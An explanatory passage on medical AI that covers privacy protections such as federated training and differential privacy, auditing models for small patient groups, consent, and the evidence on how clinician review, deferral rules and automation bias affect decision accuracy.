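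Federated training keeps the records at each hospital. Every hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends the changes in the weights to a central server, which combines them. This avoids building one large database that somebody could steal. However, *HIV-PrivFed*, which proposes a federated system for prioritising HIV tests, acknowledges that the weight changes can reveal information about the records. Federated training also does not protect against the attacks that Knolle and colleagues studied, because these target the finished model.

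It also makes errors harder to find. Suppose the 1,000 patients in group B, whose risk the score in the earlier example underestimated by about half, are spread over 50 hospitals with 20 at each. No hospital has enough of them to notice the problem. The hospitals can solve this if each reports how many events the model predicted and how many occurred, and someone adds up the counts. The totals may no longer be useful, depending on what else the hospitals do to protect them.

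### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a result. Let D be a dataset that includes Helen's record and D′ the same dataset without it. M is a procedure with some randomness in it, such as publishing a count or training a model, and S is any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> P[M(D′) in S] + δ

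and if the same holds with D and D′ swapped. In words, including Helen's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e<sup>ε</sup>, apart from a small allowance δ. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, explain that researchers often set δ at about one divided by the number of patients.

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, e<sup>ε</sup> is about 1.105. Ignoring δ, a result that had a 20% chance without Helen's record has a chance of between 18.1% and 22.1% with it, so anyone who sees the result learns very little about whether she was included. At ε = 10, e<sup>ε</sup> is about 22,000, so the formal guarantee puts almost no limit on how much her record can change that chance.

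Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many patients in a group had a heart attack. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most one. A standard method adds random noise with a typical size of 1/ε, which is 10 patients at ε = 0.1. In a group of 10,000 with 1,000 heart attacks, the published count might be 990 or 1,010, and the rate would still be about 10%. In a group of 20 with two heart attacks, the published count might be 12 or −8.

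If a trusted centre added the noise once, the problem in group B would still be visible. The score predicted 100 events among the 1,000 patients and 190 occurred, so an error of 10 either way would not hide the excess. But if each of the 50 hospitals adds its own noise before reporting, the errors only partly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by about 80, which is nearly as large as the 90 extra events an auditor is looking for.

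Asking more questions under a fixed total ε adds noise to each answer, because the values of ε add up. If an auditor wants ten counts from the same patients and the total ε must stay at 0.1, each count gets an ε of 0.01 and the typical noise rises to 100 patients.

### Who bears the cost in accuracy

To train a model privately, developers apply the same idea to its weights. Training makes many small corrections to the weights, and each patient's record contributes to some of them. The usual private method limits the size of each contribution, a step called clipping, and then adds noise.

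Clipping most affects patients whose records would produce large corrections, often because the model predicts badly for people like them. Suppose nine patients' records would each lower a weight by 1, and a tenth would raise it by 6. Together they lower it by 3. If clipping limits each patient's contribution to 2, they lower it by 7, and the tenth patient has much less influence. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) identifies clipping as one of three sources of unequal performance, along with imbalance in the data and differences between the groups' features.

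Suriyakumar and colleagues tested private training on 21,877 intensive-care stays and 112,120 chest X-rays. The table gives the c-statistics, which for the three intensive-care tasks come from logistic regression models.

| Prediction | Without privacy | With strong privacy | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.82 | 0.60 | 3.54 |
| Stay of more than three days | 0.69 | 0.60 | 3.54 |
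| Start of a drug to raise blood pressure | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Findings on chest X-rays (average of 14) | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.84 |

The losses were largest for rare outcomes, such as death and many X-ray findings. The private X-ray model did no better than guessing.

The usual fairness measures, such as the gap in accuracy between Black and White patients, barely changed. The researchers think this is because the predictions had become poor for everyone. An auditor who looked only at those gaps could have passed the private model. The researchers therefore also estimated which training patients helped most in predicting deaths. For Black patients, the most helpful group was other Black patients without privacy protection and White patients with it. These estimates varied greatly from patient to patient and came from one simple model, so they are weaker evidence than the loss of accuracy.

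Later work suggests that much of the loss was avoidable. The X-ray results had already hinted at this. The c-statistic fell to 0.51 even at an ε of 174,000, which guarantees practically no privacy, so the way the model was trained must have caused most of the loss. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) reports private models, including ones for medical images, that almost matched ordinary ones. On average, privacy did not widen the gaps between groups, though results varied more for small groups.

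Developers can reduce the performance lost to private training. Mohammadi and colleagues, who reviewed 74 studies, found that models do much better under private training if developers first train them on other data. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) describes research suggesting that the unequal loss across groups arises mainly when developers reuse settings chosen for a non-private model. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) reports better results for the worst-served classes when the clipping limit is kept from falling too low.

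Strong protection still reduces accuracy in many tasks. In one chest X-ray study in the review, the c-statistic fell from 0.897 to 0.874 at ε = 7.9 and to 0.840 at ε = 0.5. According to the review, performance is often clinically acceptable at an ε of about 10 but drops substantially at about 1. Only five of the studies examined fairness between groups, and only one of those included race, so there is little evidence that the loss of accuracy no longer falls on small groups.

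An ε of 10 may protect patients better in practice than the formula suggests, because the formula covers the worst case. But Knolle and colleagues found that blocking membership inference for everyone takes stronger protection than researchers had thought. They also found that the protection has to cover each patient rather than each record. If ε is 1 per record, a patient with ten X-rays in the data may have an ε of 10.

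Differential privacy can therefore worsen predictions for patients in small groups, but leaving it out can expose them. Suriyakumar and colleagues consider it unethical to give unusual patients weaker protection. They suggest stricter standards for companies that receive the data than for hospitals and researchers. This seems sensible for models too, since a model that stays inside a hospital has far fewer potential attackers than one anybody can download.

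### Auditing a model when group data are missing

Patients' demographic data can be missing because they preferred not to answer, staff never asked, or someone removed the answers to protect privacy. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) tested privacy-protected X-ray models by sex and age. One of its datasets has 18,000 images but records sex for only 8,608 and gives an age of 0 for 13,766. A comparison of men and women in that dataset leaves out more than half the images, and the patients in those images may differ from the rest.

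One option is to let auditors analyse the full records in a secure environment that the hospital controls, and allow only totals to leave it. This removes much of the reason to withhold race or disability from an audit. But it can't supply answers that nobody recorded, and hospitals may suppress small counts that could identify someone. If a hospital withholds every count below 10, the auditor won't learn that two patients in a group of 20 had a heart attack.

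Another is to estimate each patient's group, for example from surname and address. Suppose a method correctly classifies 95% of the 9,000 people in group A and 80% of the 1,000 in group B. It will label 1,250 people as group B, 450 of whom belong to group A. The event rate among those 1,250 will be about 15%, although the true rate in group B is 19%. The audit would still show that the 10% score is too low, but by five percentage points instead of nine.

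That calculation assumes that the method's mistakes are unrelated to health. If it recognises mainly the members of group B who live in poor neighbourhoods, the estimated rate could be too high instead. Surnames also don't indicate disability. The method needs names and addresses, which de-identification removes, so someone has to apply it before de-identification or inside a secure environment.

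### Consent to training and the effect of opting out

Getting permission to train a model on Helen's record is separate from telling her that a model is used in her care. In the US, HIPAA doesn't restrict the use of properly de-identified records, so a hospital can supply them to a developer without asking patients. Researchers who want identifiable records generally need each patient's written authorisation or a waiver from a review board.

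The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter about what counts as anonymous. Records that use codes in place of names generally remain personal data, and a model's output may also be personal data if someone can reasonably link it to a person. A developer needs a lawful basis to use such data, but consent is only one of several. The new use must also be compatible with the purpose for which the hospital collected the records.

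Most of the rules on secondary use in the EU's European Health Data Space Regulation apply from March 2029. They will allow approved applicants to use health records in secure environments for purposes that include training algorithms. Patients will have a right to opt out, with some exceptions.

Consent is hard to withdraw once a model has been trained. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe patients who agree to medical research and later have their records contributed by their hospital to a commercial foundation model. Some then withdraw consent, but their data have already influenced the model's weights. The developer could retrain the model without their data, but this is expensive and may change other patients' scores.

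Opting out beforehand avoids that problem but can make the remaining records unrepresentative. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 people in group B opt out, and these 400 are sicker than average, with 100 of the group's 190 heart attacks and strokes. The 600 who remain have 90 events, a rate of 15%. A developer who corrects the score using their records will set it at 15% for a group whose real rate is 19%. Giving each remaining record more weight makes up for the group's smaller size in the data but leaves the rate at 15%, and an audit based on the same records will not detect the error.

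Knolle and colleagues worry that if people in minority groups get worse predictions and face greater privacy risks, they may trust medical AI less and contribute fewer records, leaving the next model with even less data about them.

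## How clinician and model judgements combine

Suppose a model gives the right recommendation for 900 of 1,000 patients, and a clinician reviews them all. If she corrects 30% of the 100 wrong recommendations but wrongly overrides 5% of the 900 right ones, she gains 30 correct decisions and loses 45. The final decision is then right for 885 patients, 15 fewer than without her review.

### When review improves accuracy

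Let a be the probability that the model is right, u the probability that the reviewer spoils right advice, and c the probability that she repairs wrong advice. The accuracy of the final decisions is

a(1 − u) + (1 − a)c.

With a = 0.90, u = 0.05 and c = 0.30, this comes to 0.855 + 0.030 = 0.885. Review breaks even when the repairs equal the spoiled cases, so that (1 − a)c = au, or

c = au / (1 − a).

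In the example, c would have to be 0.045/0.10 = 0.45. The reviewer has to catch 45% of the model's errors to make up for spoiling 5% of its right advice, because she sees nine right recommendations for every wrong one. As the model improves, she has to catch a larger share of its errors to make up for spoiling the same 5%.

| Accuracy of the model | Share of errors a reviewer must repair if she spoils 5% of right advice |
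|---|---|
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 98% | Impossible |

A reviewer of the 98% accurate model can still help if she overrides it less readily. If she corrects 30% of its errors, she improves overall accuracy as long as she wrongly overrides less than about 0.6% of its correct advice.

For yes-or-no recommendations, the condition means that more than half of the reviewer's overrides must be right. The clinician in the example overrides the model 75 times and is right in 30 of those cases, or 40%. A hospital can calculate this figure only if it later learns the right answer. It might for a suspected fracture. But if Helen's doctor decides against offering a statin, nobody will know for years whether she has a heart attack, and even if she has one, that won't prove a statin would have prevented it.

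It's impossible to tell from the number of overrides alone whether review is working. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that was introducing software to detect pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 84% of the clots that the software flagged and with 97% of its negative results. They rejected 30% of the flagged clots at first but only 12% by the second year. This drop may mean that they dismissed fewer real clots or that they caught fewer false alarms. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots while others accepted nearly all of them, so u and c probably vary a lot between reviewers.

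### When some errors do more harm

The accuracy formula weights all errors equally. Suppose the model in the example checks scans for cancer, the 30 errors the reviewer corrects are all missed cancers, and the 45 errors she introduces are all healthy people sent for a needless biopsy. If a missed cancer does five times as much harm as a needless biopsy, her review lowers accuracy but leaves patients better off overall, because she prevents as much harm as 150 needless biopsies would do and causes only 45.

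Weighting errors by the harm they do can also count against the reviewer. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who thinks a thyroid lump is a harmless cyst, while the software flags it as probable cancer. Overriding the software spares the patient a biopsy if she is right, but dismisses a cancer if she is wrong. Thirty such good overrides would prevent 30 units of harm, and 45 bad ones would cause 225. Even a reviewer who repaired 60 errors while making the same 45 bad overrides, and so raised accuracy from 90% to 91.5%, would do more harm than good.

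In general, let R be the average harm that a repair prevents and S the average harm that a spoiled case causes. Review reduces harm when

(1 − a)cR > auS.

A hospital might therefore reasonably require review of a model's negative results but not its positive ones, or the other way round.

### Two judgements from the same record

A doctor's review is an independent check on a model only if their errors are unrelated. If the model is wrong in 10% of cases and the doctor in 15%, unrelated errors would mean that both are wrong in only 1.5%. In 1,000 cases, the model would make 100 errors, and the doctor working alone would get 85 of those cases right.

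But the same things tend to mislead both the doctor and the model, such as a blurred image or an incomplete medical history. Suppose the doctor is still wrong in 150 of the 1,000 cases, but 60 of those are among the 100 the model gets wrong. Without advice, she would get only 40 of those 100 right, which is already below the 45 she needs to break even.

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) reports an experiment in which 69 physicians were less accurate on the cases that the AI got wrong, even when they saw no AI output. So when a doctor and a model agree on a wrong answer, the model's advice may not have influenced the doctor. Studies of automation bias have to separate these cases from those where the advice changed the doctor's mind.

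A doctor can also go wrong by counting evidence twice when she and the model have both used it. Suppose 20% of patients like hers have pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. She sees a shadow on the X-ray that is four times as common in people with pneumonia as in those without it. That raises the odds to 4 to 4, or 50%. The model has analysed the same shadow and also gives 50%. Its result adds no new evidence, so she should stay at 50%. If she treats it as a separate finding, she multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 80%.

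Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out its consequences mathematically. In the model, advice helps by adding to what the person already knows and does harm when the person uses it badly. Someone who double-counts can therefore do worse with more information, which could never happen to a perfect reasoner.

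Whether a model's advice improves a person's decisions depends on how much of the model's information the person already has. With little overlap, advice helps even people who double-count the shared information. With moderate overlap, weak models make decisions worse and only strong ones improve them. With large overlap, the person should decide alone until the model is good enough to decide alone, so the two should never work together.

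Amin and colleagues also conclude, on theoretical grounds, that the model should eventually decide every case alone if it keeps improving while people keep using it equally badly. A hospital could postpone that point by teaching its doctors to recognise when a model is only repeating evidence they already have.

### What only the clinician knows

A reviewer is most useful when she has information the model doesn't have. A doctor can ask a patient when he stopped smoking, and a surgeon can press on a patient's abdomen. In TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical*, David Liebovitz of Northwestern University lists tone of voice and body language among the signs that AI still can't assess. A clinician may also notice a change since the last entry in the record, such as confusion that began that morning.

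In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured the value of such information in an experiment where 227 professional radiologists diagnosed past patients from chest X-rays. It was a form of vignette study, in which clinicians decide on written or pictured cases instead of live patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with a model's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray, the vital signs and the laboratory results, none of which the model had used.

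Most of the medical conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each diagnosis with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. In one version of the experiment, each radiologist read the same X-ray under all four experimental conditions, with at least two weeks between readings to make them less likely to remember it.

The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their average performance, whereas the clinical history did. Radiologists therefore have useful knowledge that the model lacks, but this alone doesn't make them good at reviewing its predictions.

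Martin (2026) reanalysed 314,400 of these assessments in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*. The radiologists' accuracy was 90.09% without the model's predictions and 90.61% with them, or about one fewer error in every 190 assessments. This small gain may not all be due to the model, since some of the radiologists saw its predictions only on their second look at an X-ray.

Gains and losses largely cancel out in the average. Agarwal and colleagues found that the predictions helped when the model was very confident and did harm when it was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed the performance of those who were already confident. The researchers attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the model too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias, and they treated its prediction as independent of what they had seen on the X-ray,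 so they counted the same evidence twice. Giving the model too little weight would only lose some of the benefit, but double-counting can make a radiologist do worse with the prediction than without it.

In Martin's analysis, radiologists who were less accurate without the model tended to improve more with it, which isn't surprising, as they had more errors to correct. But an earlier analysis of 140 of the radiologists found that unaided performance did not consistently predict who would benefit. Martin also found that, among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy improved more. Each standard deviation in that match was associated with about half a percentage point of extra improvement, roughly as large as the average gain. Both of Martin's findings are correlations, so they don't show that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy would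 help.

Developers could also give the model the clinical history, but Agarwal and colleagues explain that logistics and privacy law make such data hard to obtain for training. If developers overcome these obstacles, the radiologist's advantage will shrink, though no dataset will contain what a doctor notices when a patient walks in.

### What pooled experiments show

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, cites the "fundamental theorem" of medical informatics, that a person and a computer together will outperform either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this idea on 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Some participants were doctors, but others were students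 or paid online workers, and many tasks were not medical.

The same researchers have since built a version that updates itself and covers only generative AI, such as language models. The October 2026 edition of *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pools 420 papers. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so errors may remain.

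Both analyses use Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation so that experiments with different scales can be averaged together. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average person with AI scores higher than about 74% of people without it. The table gives each average with its 95% confidence interval.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
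| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI against the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

AI improved people's performance, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The 2026 figure in the bottom row comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself.

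The 2024 analysis also found that when people outperformed the AI, combining the two gave better results than either alone (g = +0.46). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54), although it still did much better than people alone.

One set of experiments illustrates this by using the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. People identified 81% of birds correctly without help and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time without help and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 cases, so c in the accuracy formula was at least 0.63. In the hotel task, they introduced four more errors in every 100 cases than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are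 better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

Results varied enormously between experiments, so these averages cannot be used to predict how one hospital's radiologists will do with one product. The comparison with "the better of the two" also depends on already knowing the results, whereas a hospital has to decide in advance whether its doctors or its software are better at a task, often without a good test of either.

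*Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, which analysed data from 52 clinical studies, found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that a clinician working with AI rarely does better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians benefited more from AI than senior ones.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial, published in 2024, that randomly assigned fifty physicians to work with or without a language model. They had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, even though the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

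How the judgements are combined matters, though. *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx*, from UCSF CODEX, the diagnostic excellence programme at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a 2025 study by Zöller, Berger and colleagues. They used a formula to combine language models' diagnoses with 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians, covering more than 2,000 written cases. The combinations were the most accurate. A formula can give each opinion a sensible weight, which the radiologists in the X-ray experiment failed to do. But this method needs a doctor's diagnosis as well as the model's for every case, so it saves no labour.

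### The argument against compulsory oversight

In August 2026, JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion piece by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at gathering information from patients, making diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic diseases. They say that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than the two together, so adding a doctor to correct its errors will probably make care worse. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" of these areas by 2030.

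Much of the argument depends on the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. They suggest two reasons why a doctor's involvement can make the AI's decisions worse. People tend to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate, and experts do this the most, which means a high u. Doctors who rely on AI may also lose skill, which would lower c. They compare medicine with chess, where by 2017 computers alone had overtaken teams of people and computers.

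Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out the evidence behind the claims about the five tasks:

- Google's AMIE, a medical chatbot, took part in 159 simulated consultations. Physicians who assessed them rated its questions about the patient's complaint favourably in 97% of cases, against 50% for human doctors.
- OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases. Twenty internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302.
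- A Microsoft system diagnosed 56 difficult cases correctly about four times as often as physicians, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.
- In a randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days. Those with standard care took more than 56.

Only the insulin trial tested AI on live patients. It is strong evidence that software can do a narrow task well, but it doesn't show that oversight makes things worse. It compared the software with standard care, and the reported results include no third group whose doctors reviewed each of the software's doses.

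The authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. This affects the argument about oversight more than the argument about ability. In a written case, somebody else has already examined the patient and decided what to record, and the doctor has no other information. The doctor can't correct an error by noticing something that was left out, so written cases may make c look lower than it is in a clinic. Chess has the same limitation as a comparison, because both players see the whole board.

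Simulated cases may also make reviewers look better than they are in practice. The 50 physicians in the 2024 trial spent about nine minutes on each case and had no other patients waiting. In a Lancet viewpoint, *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh (2026) argues that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce review to a cursory approval. If so, c would be lower in a clinic than in an experiment, and u might be too, because a doctor who approves every output never changes a correct one. Oversight would then mostly waste time rather than cause harm.

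A model that is more accurate than doctors does not necessarily do better alone than with a doctor's help. The finding that it does is an average over many experiments. According to the accuracy formula, a doctor who is less accurate than the model overall can still improve its decisions if she makes mistakes on different cases and rarely overrides the model when it is right. Her corrections would most likely come from bedside knowledge that written cases leave out. Nobody has shown whether doctors in live care can use that knowledge selectively enough.

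Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI healthcare company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. That is a reason to check their choice of studies, though Medical Economics notes that they do mention some with opposite results, in which doctors matched or outperformed AI at diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm disorder and cases with atypical features.

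John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, replied in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) by questioning whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. He also doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. The same week, the association, which has an interest of its own, published a framework that keeps physicians central to care. Whyte doesn't really dispute that AI may be better at the five tasks. He argues that medicine consists of more than those tasks, which could be true even if a doctor shouldn't be checking the diagnosis.

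Jolene Ackerson, a consultant and former physician assistant, gave a more direct answer in Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* (2026). She recalls patients in a neurological intensive care unit whose scans and scores showed no change. She thought something was wrong and acted, and she says the outcome would have been different each time if she hadn't. Written cases can't capture repairs like these. But she describes only the times her instinct was right. To know whether such instincts help overall, a hospital would also have to count the times a clinician acted on one and the patient was stable.

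### Dividing the cases between them

Both sides of this dispute mostly discuss having a doctor review everything the model produces. The alternative is to split the cases between doctor and model with a deferral rule. In the experiments pooled in *AutoAnalysis*, people and AI did better together when they divided the work, but this is a correlation, and other features of the experiments may explain it.

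A deferral rule compares two expected losses for each case, where the expected loss is the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it would do. The rule passes the case on when

model's expected loss > clinician's expected loss + cost of the clinician's time.

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, the model is confident about 70 and uncertain about 30. Every error does the same harm, and time is not counted for now.

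| | 70 confident cases | 30 uncertain cases | Expected errors in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate | 2% | 25% | |
| Clinician's error rate | 6% | 12% | |
| Model decides all | 1.4 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Clinician decides all | 4.2 | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Model decides confident cases, clinician the rest | 1.4 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

The split produces fewer errors than the clinician or the model would make alone, although the clinician sees only 30 of the cases. She doesn't need to be good at spotting the model's mistakes, because the rule sends her the cases where she is more reliable than the model.

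The value of the clinician's time can change the rule for when to defer to her. When the model is uncertain, deferring to her reduces the probability of an error from 25% to 12%, so she has to decide about eight such cases to prevent one error. That is probably worth her time if the errors are serious, but probably not if an error only means that a patient has to repeat a form. When the model is confident, deferring to her would increase errors, regardless of the value of her time.

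An early clinical example is CoDoC, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2023. It learned when to defer to clinicians by training on past cases that included the model's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. On archived scans from UK breast screening, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual reading by two clinicians, without missing more cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by about two-thirds. Because the scans were archived, the test couldn't show how radiologists would behave once they no longer read the easy cases.

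Agarwal and colleagues used their X-ray experiment to calculate how best to divide cases between radiologists and the model, accounting for the cost of radiologists' time. Each case could go to the model, to a radiologist, or to a radiologist who could see the model's prediction. For most patients, it was best to let either the model or the radiologist decide alone. Many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with the prediction if radiologists had correctly combined it with their own judgement.

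In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a fact-checking experiment. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's prediction on the uncertain cases did no harm but had almost no benefit. People also made less effort when they saw a confident prediction, which is another reason to automate those cases.

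Their method assumes that a person's chance of being right depends only on how confident the AI is. Amin and colleagues point out that this assumption usually fails when the person and the AI share evidence, as a radiologist and an image classifier do. Deferral rules also tend to treat the clinician's accuracy as fixed. In the example, the clinician's 12% error rate might rise if she spent all day on uncertain cases, or fall if she had more time for each one.

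The rule also depends on the model's confidence being justified, which may not be true for every group. Suppose the model is confident about 700 of 1,000 patients and wrong about 14 of them, which is the 2% in the table. If 100 of the 700 belong to a small group and 10 of the 14 errors are in that group, the model's error rate is 10% for the small group and less than 1% for everyone else. A clinician would be wrong about only six of the 100, so the rule leads to four extra errors in the group. Under the rule, no clinician sees these patients, because the model is confident about all of them.

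If the hospital knew this, it could send the group's confident cases to clinicians and reduce the errors from 14 to 10. But a random check of 70 confident cases would include about ten patients from the group and probably one error among them, and nobody would recognise one error as a pattern. The hospital would have to check many more of the group's cases to see the pattern.

A model can also be less confident than it should be about a group of patients. The rule then sends too many of them to a clinician, and they may wait longer for a decision that the model would have got right. Clinicians' accuracy can vary between groups too. A clinician who is wrong about 12% of uncertain cases on average might be wrong about 30% in a group whose symptoms she was never taught to recognise. If the model were wrong about 25% of the uncertain cases in that group, the rule would send those patients to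 the clinician even though the model was more accurate.

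## Why reviewers miss wrong recommendations and what helps

The clinician in the earlier example, who reviewed 1,000 recommendations, accepted 70 of the 100 wrong ones and rejected 45 of the 900 right ones. Reducing one kind of mistake can increase the other. If a warning about the software made her twice as likely to override its recommendations, she would correct 60 wrong ones instead of 30, but she would also reject 90 right ones instead of 45. Her final decision would then be right for 870 patients, down from 885.

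### Accepting wrong advice

Researchers can measure how wrong advice affects doctors by planting errors in it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences led in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with the usual reference sources. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

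Three other physicians, who didn't know which group a participant was in, marked the answers. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
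| Right diagnosis in first place | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These are averages over all six cases. If the planted errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the reasoning score in those cases fell by about 28 points. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the drop was probably larger among those who did. The training didn't make the physicians immune to bad advice. It may still have helped, but the trial can't show whether it did because every participant was trained.

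Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the result is the ordinary effect of wrong information. Doctors also make more mistakes when they receive a false laboratory result, and nobody would call that automation bias.

The trial's design gives this objection some force. A low score doesn't show how carefully a physician checked the advice, since she may have thought hard about it, found it plausible and still been wrong. To isolate a bias towards machines, the trial would have needed a group that received the same errors from another source, such as a colleague's note. It also had no group without advice. The comparison group could use correct answers from ChatGPT, so a physician who spotted every planted error and then worked out the case alone could still have scored lower than someone in that group.

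The remedy depends on why doctors miss wrong advice. If they aren't checking it, a hospital can try to make them check. If they are checking it and it still looks right, they need information that would expose the error.

A wrong answer can look right to a careful doctor partly because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one encounters. A doctor who reads that a breathless patient probably has a clot in the lung may ask about long flights and swollen legs but never about a cough. Language models add to the problem by supplying fluent reasons for the answer. Time matters too, because accepting a recommendation takes a second and checking it can take several minutes.

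### When patients' outcomes contradict the software

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors lose faith in bad software once they see what happens to their patients. It reports two online experiments with 223 doctors, 105 in the first and 118 in the second. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The doctors learned that an AI had classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. They decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether that patient recovered.

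The labels had no bearing on how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Patients treated | Average rating of the drug | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
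| Effective drug, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "high sensitivity" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "low sensitivity" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the doctors withheld a good drug from 44% of the patients with the "low" label. In the second, they believed that a useless drug worked, and worked better for the patients the AI had picked out.

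The doctors' own choices made it harder for them to discover that the drug was useless, because they left few untreated patients to compare with the treated ones. In the second experiment, the average doctor treated 23 or 24 of the 30 patients with the "high" label, and about 16 of those treated recovered. Four or five of the six or seven untreated patients also recovered, which is the same rate. Vinas and colleagues point to earlier research in which people overestimated how well a treatment worked when they used it often and recoveries were common.

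The experiments do not show that the labels misled doctors *because* they came from an AI. Every doctor saw AI labels, so the experiments did not compare them with labels from another source. The same researchers had previously found the same pattern among members of the public, in a version that did not explicitly attribute the labels to AI. In the first experiment, doctors who considered the AI reliable or had a positive attitude to AI in general were not significantly more influenced by the labels than other doctors. Both findings fit the view of Zwaan and colleagues that wrong information misleads people whatever its source.

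Following the labels may also have been sensible. The disease was invented, so the doctors had no knowledge of their own to check the labels against, and nobody had told them whether the system was validated or experimental. Vinas and colleagues accept that this could explain the treatment decisions, but they find it a less convincing explanation for the ratings, which the doctors gave after seeing all 60 outcomes.

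Doctors in live care rarely get feedback that quickly, so they are even less likely to discover a bad system from their own cases. Even a hospital that combines many doctors' results needs some patients whose doctors overrode the software, so that it can compare them with patients whose doctors followed it.

### Rejecting right advice

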